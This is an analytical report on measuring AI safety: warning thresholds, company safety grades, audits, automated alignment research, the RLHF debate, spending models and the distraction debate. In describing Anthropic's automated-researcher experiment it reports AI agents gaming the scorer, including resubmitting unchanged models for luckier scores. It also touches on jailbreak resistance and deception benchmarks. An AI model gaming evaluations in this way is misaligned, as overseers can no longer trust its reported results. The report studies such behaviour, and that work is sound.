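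Anthropic has adopted some of these ideas. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power. It also includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

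Some easily collected numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects of the same kind. One commenter, replying to METR researcher Thomas Kwa's post about the figure, wrote that the extra code may also go into testing more ideas without finding good ones more often.

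The most informative metrics may be the ones companies least want to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to auditors or governments, or that governments publish totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company that was far ahead.

### False alarms and late ones

Since nobody can say exactly where a threshold is, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting at a lower level. The size of the margin depends on how quickly the indicator grows and how slowly the developer reacts:

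warning level = dangerous level / 2^(reaction time / doubling time)

Reaction time includes the wait until the next assessment and the time needed to put protections in place. In February, Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months. Suppose a developer assesses its models every 6 months, needs another 6 months to put protections in place, and tracks an indicator that doubles every 4 months. The indicator could double three times before the protections were ready, so the warning level should be 1/8 of the estimated dangerous level. If the true dangerous level could be as low as a quarter of the estimate, the warning level should be 1/32 of the estimate.

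Such a wide margin makes early alarms likely. The warning will come 20 months ahead if the original estimate of the dangerous level is right, and 28 months ahead if danger begins at four times that level. In the meantime, the developer may delay useful products or spend money on protections it doesn't yet need. People may also take later warnings less seriously. But a late alarm could be much worse, because new security can't bring back a model that someone has already stolen.

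How sure a developer should be before it acts depends on these costs. Let p be the probability that the threshold is near, H the harm that a response would avert if it is, and F the cost of responding if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + H)

Suppose a timely response to a threshold crossing would avert 100 units of harm. Extra monitoring and an outside review that cost 1 unit would be worthwhile if the probability of a crossing exceeded about 1%, while a pause that cost 50 units would require a probability above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that one threshold shouldn't trigger every response. Low-cost measures can begin when a crossing is merely plausible, as Anthropic privately thought it was in August. It would then make little difference whether the best estimate of the speed-up was 1.97 or 2.

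The formula also clarifies the disagreement about unilateral pauses. If competitors carried on, a pause by one company might avert only 10 of the 100 units of harm. At the same cost of 50, that company would have to be more than 83% sure before pausing alone. If all the leading developers paused together, and the ratio of cost to harm were still 50 to 100, the threshold would be 33%.

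## Do grades for AI companies measure risk?

A developer's managers decide whether to pause, tighten security or let outsiders examine its models, and no test of a model can predict their decisions. Some outside groups therefore grade the companies themselves. The best-known grades are probably those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. A separate index, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, scores models rather than companies.

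### How the index works

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, mostly from public documents such as system cards, safety policies and news reports. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published policy for managing severe risks), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

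Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, and so on down to 0 for an F, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, so two of them could read the same evidence and reasonably give different grades.

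Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a company gains as much from being open as from being prepared for a catastrophe. Two of the indicators of information sharing have little to do with how likely a company's models are to hurt anyone: whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled.

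Anthropic led in five of the six domains, though, so its first place doesn't depend on the equal weights. Averaging the published letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.6, OpenAI about 2.1 and Google DeepMind about 2.0. If existential safety counted for half the total, Anthropic would get about 2.1, OpenAI about 1.8 and Google DeepMind about 1.6.

### A year of scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded seven of the same companies a year earlier.

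| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Six of the seven improved. Between the December 2025 edition and the summer 2026 one, however, four companies fell by a full or partial letter grade and only Meta rose. Whether the industry got better or worse therefore depends on which earlier edition is used for comparison.

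Changes to the index could explain many of these differences. The summer 2025 edition had 33 indicators and six reviewers, only four of whom served on the 2026 panel. The institute has since added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and dropped two tests of how well models resist attack. If the three new reviewers each graded a third of a letter more generously than the other four, the average would be 0.14 higher than if all seven graded alike. That is most of OpenAI's gain and seven times Anthropic's. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the average change among the four returning reviewers without revealing how any of them graded.

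Anthropic's grades in individual areas also changed more than its total, which stayed almost the same. Its grades for governance and information sharing fell from A- to B and from A- to B+, while its grade for safety frameworks rose from C to B-. The rise is odd because Anthropic had weakened its pause commitments in the meantime, and one reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Perhaps the reviewers gave more weight to the detail in the new policy, or the new reviewers were more lenient.

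### Existential safety

Existential safety was the industry's weakest domain in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and ranked them higher only for doing more relevant research and giving more support to outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, arguing that detecting a problem inside a model doesn't prevent it.

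These grades measure how well a company has prepared, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The French company Mistral got an F, but a company whose models are well behind the best may be less able to cause a catastrophe. The institute deliberately includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so not all nine are at the frontier.

In an invented example, company A's models would cause 100 units of expected harm a year without safeguards, and company B's would cause 5. Company A prevents 90% of the harm and company B prevents 20%, which leaves 10 units from A and 4 from B. Company A deserves the better grade but is still more dangerous.

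### Scoring the policies line by line

The French nonprofit SaferAI uses a more detailed method, but only for safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

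Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Scores run from 0%, for a framework that never mentions the subject, to 100%. A partial treatment gets 25%, and a decent one with important gaps gets 50%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them, which they can't do with the confidential grades behind the *AI Safety Index*.

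Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing new provisions.

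Under this method, a company gets credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. It can score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a company may do more or less than it commits to in its framework. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

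### Do better policies go with less harm?

Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between the median and the best existing practice could make AI substantially safer, if better frameworks go with lower risk. They assume this link but don't test it. The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough check of the link, because their "current harms" domain includes safety benchmarks and serious incidents.

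| Company | SaferAI's framework score | Index grade, safety frameworks | Index grade, current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

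Across all nine companies, the two sets of index grades have a rank correlation of about 0.74, so companies with better frameworks tend to have better records. But the top three account for nearly all of this correlation, and among the other six it is 0.06. Meta and xAI have published frameworks but did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not.

One reason may be that the frameworks mostly address catastrophes. xAI's F reflects reports that people used Grok to produce sexual abuse imagery and to undress people in photographs, including minors, and a policy on biological weapons would not have stopped that. The panel also graded both domains, so a reviewer with a good opinion of a company may have given it higher grades in both. Companies with more users also have more chances to be sued. Lawsuits over suicides counted against both OpenAI and Google.

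The evidence on safeguards is a little more encouraging. In FAR.AI's test of four leading models, the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the better framework scores, held, while those of Google and xAI were easy to break. With only four companies, there is a one in six chance of this result even if framework scores and safeguards are unrelated. A rich company with a large safety team may produce both a long policy and a good classifier, in which case making another company improve its policy wouldn't necessarily improve its safeguards.

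Policy and practice can be compared more directly on whistleblowing, because the index assesses both. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. For example, Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

This is weak evidence that companies with good frameworks also have good safeguards, and almost no evidence that the frameworks cause the safeguards. A company can also get a high grade while it has a serious failure that nobody outside it knows about. Anthropic had the top overall score in both summer editions, which came out before it disclosed the gap in its bioweapon classifiers on its contractor platforms. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

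### The top grade and "not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists declared the firm "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the declaration, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). It accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Six days later the declaration had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

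A reader can agree with both the index's grade and *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic received the highest grade of the nine companies, but it was a C+, and the index's own report describes even the strongest companies as far from adequate. Ranking first doesn't make a company safe. Several reviewers also described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which is close to the wording of the statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as a safety company, and doesn't claim that its rivals are safer.

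Some people have taken part in both. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers in 2026, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a reviewer in 2025, signed the statement. So did Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, its president.

The two judgements treat a company's public warnings about extreme risks in opposite ways. The index has an indicator for whether company leaders give such warnings, and an evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists several by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories hold such warnings against the company because it is building what it warns about. Both readings make sense, because a frank warning helps governments prepare but doesn't make the product less dangerous.

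Neither organisation is neutral, since both campaign on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute states that it publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several prominent members of the panel share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. This could easily make all the grades harsher, but it is less clear why it would favour Anthropic over Google.

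A preference for certain kinds of company could affect the ranking, however. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the controls they need. This is partly fair, since one indicator assesses whether a company prevents users from training away its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But users can also remove controls, and openness doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

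### What outside auditors could add

Graders who rely on public documents can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little of what it does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors get secure access to private information, including training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The auditors would check the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, not just its models. An auditor with that access might have found the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms much sooner.

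Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing the idea adopted.

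Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in December 2026 to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

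A company can truthfully say it passed an outside audit whether the auditor searched thoroughly or mostly read policies, but a thorough audit is better evidence that its safeguards have no serious gaps. Suppose one company in five has a serious hidden gap and auditors never raise false alarms. If a thorough auditor finds 80% of such gaps, a clean result lowers the chance of a gap from 20% to about 5%. If an auditor who mostly reads policies finds only 10% of them, a clean result lowers it to about 18%.

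A company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. To keep companies from shopping around for one, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. Audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change, which for an AI system can happen within days.

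Audits could also help test whether good policies lead to good safeguards, if auditors measured the same things at all six companies, such as the share of dangerous requests blocked. With so few companies, only a correlation above about 0.8 would clearly stand out from chance. Repeating the audits every year would give better evidence, because researchers could see whether a company's safeguards improve after it strengthens its policy.

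## How much of an improvement can be credited to safety work?

If auditors found that safeguards had improved at all six companies, they would still have to find out why. The models may have become more capable, which raises scores on many safety benchmarks without safety work. Customers may have insisted on reliability, since a law firm won't pay for a model that invents court cases. A new law may have forced the companies to act. Or the companies may have changed their tests, as Anthropic did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

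Some of these explanations overlap with safety work. If a law caused part of an improvement, technical research can't take credit for that part, but safety work as a whole can, because it includes policy. Commercial pressure may explain why a company paid for a fix that safety researchers had invented. The fix works, but the company might have found something similar without them. An experiment that shows whether a method works can't show whether someone else would soon have developed it anyway.

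Even when everyone agrees on the causes, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a model fails 100 times per million requests. Greater capability would halve the failures, and safety training would remove 60% of whatever remained, so together they cut the rate to 20. Safety training prevents 60 failures if we count it first, but only 30 if we count it second, because capability has already removed half. Reporting a proportion avoids this problem, since safety training removes 60% of failures in either order, as long as the two effects multiply.

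### Changing one thing at a time

The strongest evidence comes from testing one model with and without a safety method, keeping everything else the same. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, reports tests of this kind with AI agents acting as the safety researchers. The tests covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

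For each kind, Chen and colleagues chose a small open-weight model and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on it for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate program for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The original model was the control. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to train the model on answers from a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Greater capability and a change of test therefore can't easily explain the gains.

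They measured success as:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 91% on a benchmark has closed 85% of the gap between its starting score and 100%. Results from different benchmarks were combined using the geometric mean, which penalises narrow fixes. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another counts as 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give.

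According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. For deception, the average across several runs was 85%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best result from roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues also caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

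But luck can't explain most of the improvement. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost every comparison using Petri, the automated audit, which was not used to choose them.

Human safety researchers deserve some of the credit too. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it used only one run with the review and one without.

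Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 experienced researchers, whose proposals for deception closed only 20% of the gap on average. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the paper doesn't treat this as a direct contest.

The paper lists several limitations. The benchmarks and audits are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured. The results may not extend to research problems where success is hard to judge, or to failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

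In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model and a leading commercial one. This version had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

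How much that full training achieved depends on what it is compared with. It closed 72% of the gap compared with leaving the early version alone, but only seven percentage points more than 60 hours of automated work did. The second comparison is unfair to Anthropic's usual training, because Sonnet 5 chose the method that scored best on this same audit and worked on only these ten problems. Still, the comparison is relevant because the realistic alternative to a piece of safety work is often a cheaper piece of safety work.

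### Before and after

When a developer adds a safeguard to a product already in use, the period before can serve as the control, but this is weaker evidence because other things change at the same time. The 40-fold rise in the time needed to jailbreak leading systems is roughly a before-and-after comparison, but the two systems may have come from different companies. Companies also tend to add safeguards after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without them.

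A comparison group helps:

effect = change where the safeguard was added − change where it wasn't

In a hypothetical example, a company adds a filter to its chat app but not to the service it sells to programmers. Harmful answers fall from 50 to 20 per million in the app and from 50 to 40 per million in the other service. Because the service without the filter also improved by 10 per million, about 10 of the app's drop of 30 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves about 20 as the filter's effect.

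Comparing how the rate of harm changes on a filtered service and an unfiltered one assumes that both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also assumes that blocked attackers don't move to the unfiltered service. If they do, the rate falls on the filtered service and rises on the other, and the filter gets credit for preventing harm that only moved between them.

### Comparing developers, and asking experts

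Comparisons between developers, such as Wang and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak resistance, are even weaker evidence, because companies differ in wealth, staff and customers as well as in safety work. The evidence would be better if several companies adopted the same safeguard at different times. Researchers could then check whether each company improved when it adopted the safeguard and not before.

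Expert judgement may be the only way to assess the effect of research that no company has used yet. In an early online discussion, someone asked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, which safety research had reduced existential risk. He found it hard to separate direct effects from indirect ones. An algorithm from today's research probably won't be used unchanged, and if it works, someone would probably have developed it later anyway. Its main value may be to speed up the development of the next one.

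Christiano imagined that AI suddenly became dangerous and developers had to use whatever techniques they already had. He expected them to rely on training from human feedback and thought their familiarity with it would help. He thought written arguments about deceptive AI might lead staff to notice warning signs and pause, and he saw a modest chance that interpretability research would reveal a serious problem in time. He also expected company governance and the people on safety teams to matter a lot, but thought their effects would be harder to trace to safety work.

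His answer gives reasons but no quantities, and it concerns an emergency that hasn't happened. Outsiders can still check part of it by finding out whether developers use a technique, since a technique that nobody uses can't have reduced risk directly.

### When safety work raises risk

All of these methods can also show that safety work did harm. People in the field accept this possibility in principle. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* says that some people's work is probably net negative, but that "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly".

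Much of the disagreement is about training from human feedback. In the usual version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. The method made models better at doing what people want, which also made them easier to sell.

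Paul Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make progress on harder ones, and that several safety proposals more ambitious than RLHF use the same technical components. He also thought the commercial effect of RLHF was small, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

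A critic replied in the comments that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic argued that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, its easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had already become.

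Christiano and the critic turned out to disagree less than it had seemed once they compared figures. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that and guessed that the increase might bring artificial general intelligence one or two weeks closer. The critic thought this money was three to five times as likely to speed up progress as ordinary AI investment, which would raise the estimate to roughly three to ten weeks.

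The best evidence came from two OpenAI models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Comparing the two models is close to a controlled experiment, but other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. The critic instead cited the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without human feedback, but that argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

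Another commenter argued that if someone else would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work had no effect, and if not, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but both the benefits and the harm have to be judged against the same assumption about what would have happened without his work. If it made the method available a year earlier, it deserves credit for one year of better-behaved models and blame for one year of faster commercialisation.

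Safety research can also directly speed up capabilities research. For example, researchers may have to build an agent that can deceive its overseers before they can study how an agent might do so. One commenter worried that the most realistic experiments of this kind would advance the same abilities that make future systems dangerous.

Safety research can also increase risk by creating false confidence, even if it never helps anyone build a better product. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments, even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage it. Many alignment tasks have no clear test of success. Agents that share parameters and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they appear.

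A fairly accurate test can increase risk if people rely on it too much. Suppose that one model in ten has dangerous goals. Without a test, a developer uses its models only for minor tasks, where a dangerous model would do 1 unit of harm, so expected harm is 0.1 units per model. A new test then catches 80% of dangerous models, and the developer trusts those that pass with important tasks, where a dangerous model would do 20 units of harm. Expected harm rises to 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 units per model. The test would have to catch more than 95% of dangerous models for this use of it to reduce expected harm.

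### What funders can count

Even simple counts of safety papers depend heavily on definitions. Safety papers made up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025 at the conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* (2026), up from 0.5% in 2020. *Brainrot* (2026), which counts safety papers more broadly at a similar set of conferences, puts the share at about 12% in 2025 and 9% in 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that only about 2% of all AI research concerned safety, although the amount of safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023.

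Staff numbers are rougher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The estimate is "an intuitive guess" based on organisations' team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years kept going up and suggested that the current one might be too low by 50% to 100%. Another noted that the number of technical safety staff was growing by 21% a year, while the number of people working on AI capabilities seemed to be growing by 30% to 40%. If so, safety's share of the workforce was shrinking.

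Spending is becoming a worse measure of effort as AI does more of the work. The automated researchers in the Anthropic experiment cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150. A funder that switched from people to agents could cut its spending sharply and still get more research.

Papers, staff and money would all rise just as quickly if the new work mainly helped developers sell products.

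### A model of how much to spend

Cost-effectiveness models try to bridge the gap between money and risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the question as one of ordinary economics. Society can consume its income now or give up some of it for a better chance of surviving to enjoy the future. The risk of extinction falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

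Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α determines how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by assuming what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem.

| Input | Main estimate | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
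| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the main estimates, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. These figures give no weight to future generations. They are large because American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

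But in a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. With Jones's other main estimates, any spending is worthwhile only if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 15% of the removable risk. Jones has no data on whether the true figure is 5% or 50%, and treats every value from 0% to 99% as equally likely.

The model isn't evidence that safety work reduces risk, because its formula assumes that spending reduces risk and can never raise it. Its main result is still useful, but it is conditional. If money can buy even a moderate reduction in a risk of about 1%, rich countries should be spending far more than they do.

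Models of individual projects have the same weakness. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates how much research a programme leads to, rather than its effect on risk, but acknowledges that most of its assumptions followed "a short moment of thought". Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated that one new safety researcher does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to highly effective charities. That result assumes each doubling of total research removes 5% of the risk, a figure Hazem says nobody has measured. If the risk starts at 10%, four doublings would lower it to 8.1% on this assumption, but only to 9.6% if each doubling removed 1%. Hazem later found that a key input, a group's forecast of catastrophe, should have been 25% instead of 0.75%, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical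 assumptions imply.

Michael Dickens, commenting on that post, thought its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. A 2023 model by the research group Rethink Priorities does include this possibility. According to another commenter, its defaults give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect a 70% chance of being good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of making things worse.

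Because the model can also include a very long future for humanity, the stakes attached to those small chances are enormous. Even with 150,000 simulations, the estimated value of reducing existential risk could be positive in one run and negative in the next. The estimate stabilized only after billions of simulations, and by then it depended mostly on guesses about how long humanity will last and how fast it will spread through space.

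Dickens suggests that anyone considering a career in AI safety should first be able to explain how past safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. Funders could ask applicants the same thing, along with which developer would use the result and whether anyone could test a model with and without the new method. Theoretical and policy work often couldn't be tested this way, so funders couldn't reasonably require it of every project.

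## Does attention to distant risks come at the expense of present harms?

Money and staff devoted to research on future catastrophes aren't available to fight the harms that AI already causes. Many critics think the people hurt by existing systems have lost out as a result. This criticism became prominent in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

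Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It said this portrayal also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential risk as a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and urged people to focus on today's problems.

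David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made perhaps the most detailed version of the case. He used to work at an Oxford institute connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of AI safety research. He told Pierson and Gibert, in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, that lobbying about extinction had produced a backlash against all AI regulation, and that universities could hardly compete with the money and media attention that existential risk attracts. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Haimes that people worried about extinction had captured the term "AI safety", which he said should also cover military AI and data theft.

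Critics writing about the global South ask who gets to decide what the worst outcome is. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue that the answer depends on culture, including what people mean by "intelligence". They are more worried that rich countries and their companies will write the rules for AI and everyone else will have to live with systems built around foreign values.

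These critics claim that warnings about extinction reduce public concern about present harms, that the warnings divert money and researchers, and that they divert legislation. They also claim that work on distant risks escapes accountability because nobody can check its results. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

### A formal version of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from articles and interviews in the popular media:

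1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

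The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have also long dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

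They also reject the second premise, because attention to AI isn't a fixed quantity:

attention to present harms = total attention to AI × share that goes to present harms

If warnings about extinction reduce the share of attention going to present harms from 80% to 60%, present harms get more attention only if total attention grows by more than a third. Growth from 100 units to 150 would raise attention to present harms from 80 units to 90, while growth to 120 would lower it to 72. The argument does not show whether total attention grows enough.

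The second premise seems stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow, though. If politicians replaced bills about present harms with bills about future AI, that would be a distraction without any further premise. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the new proposals replace the old ones or add to them. Even if this version of the argument fails, its conclusion could still be true. For example, attention to existential risk could draw grants and researchers away from present harms, which isn't one of the four effects.

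Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims that distant risks distract from present harms are "largely unsupported", although they accept there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Readers can check the paper's logic themselves, but its conclusion also depends on which examples of laws and company behaviour it uses.

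### Public concern

The claim about public concern has had the most direct test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first and third were Americans, and those in the second were split between Americans and Britons.

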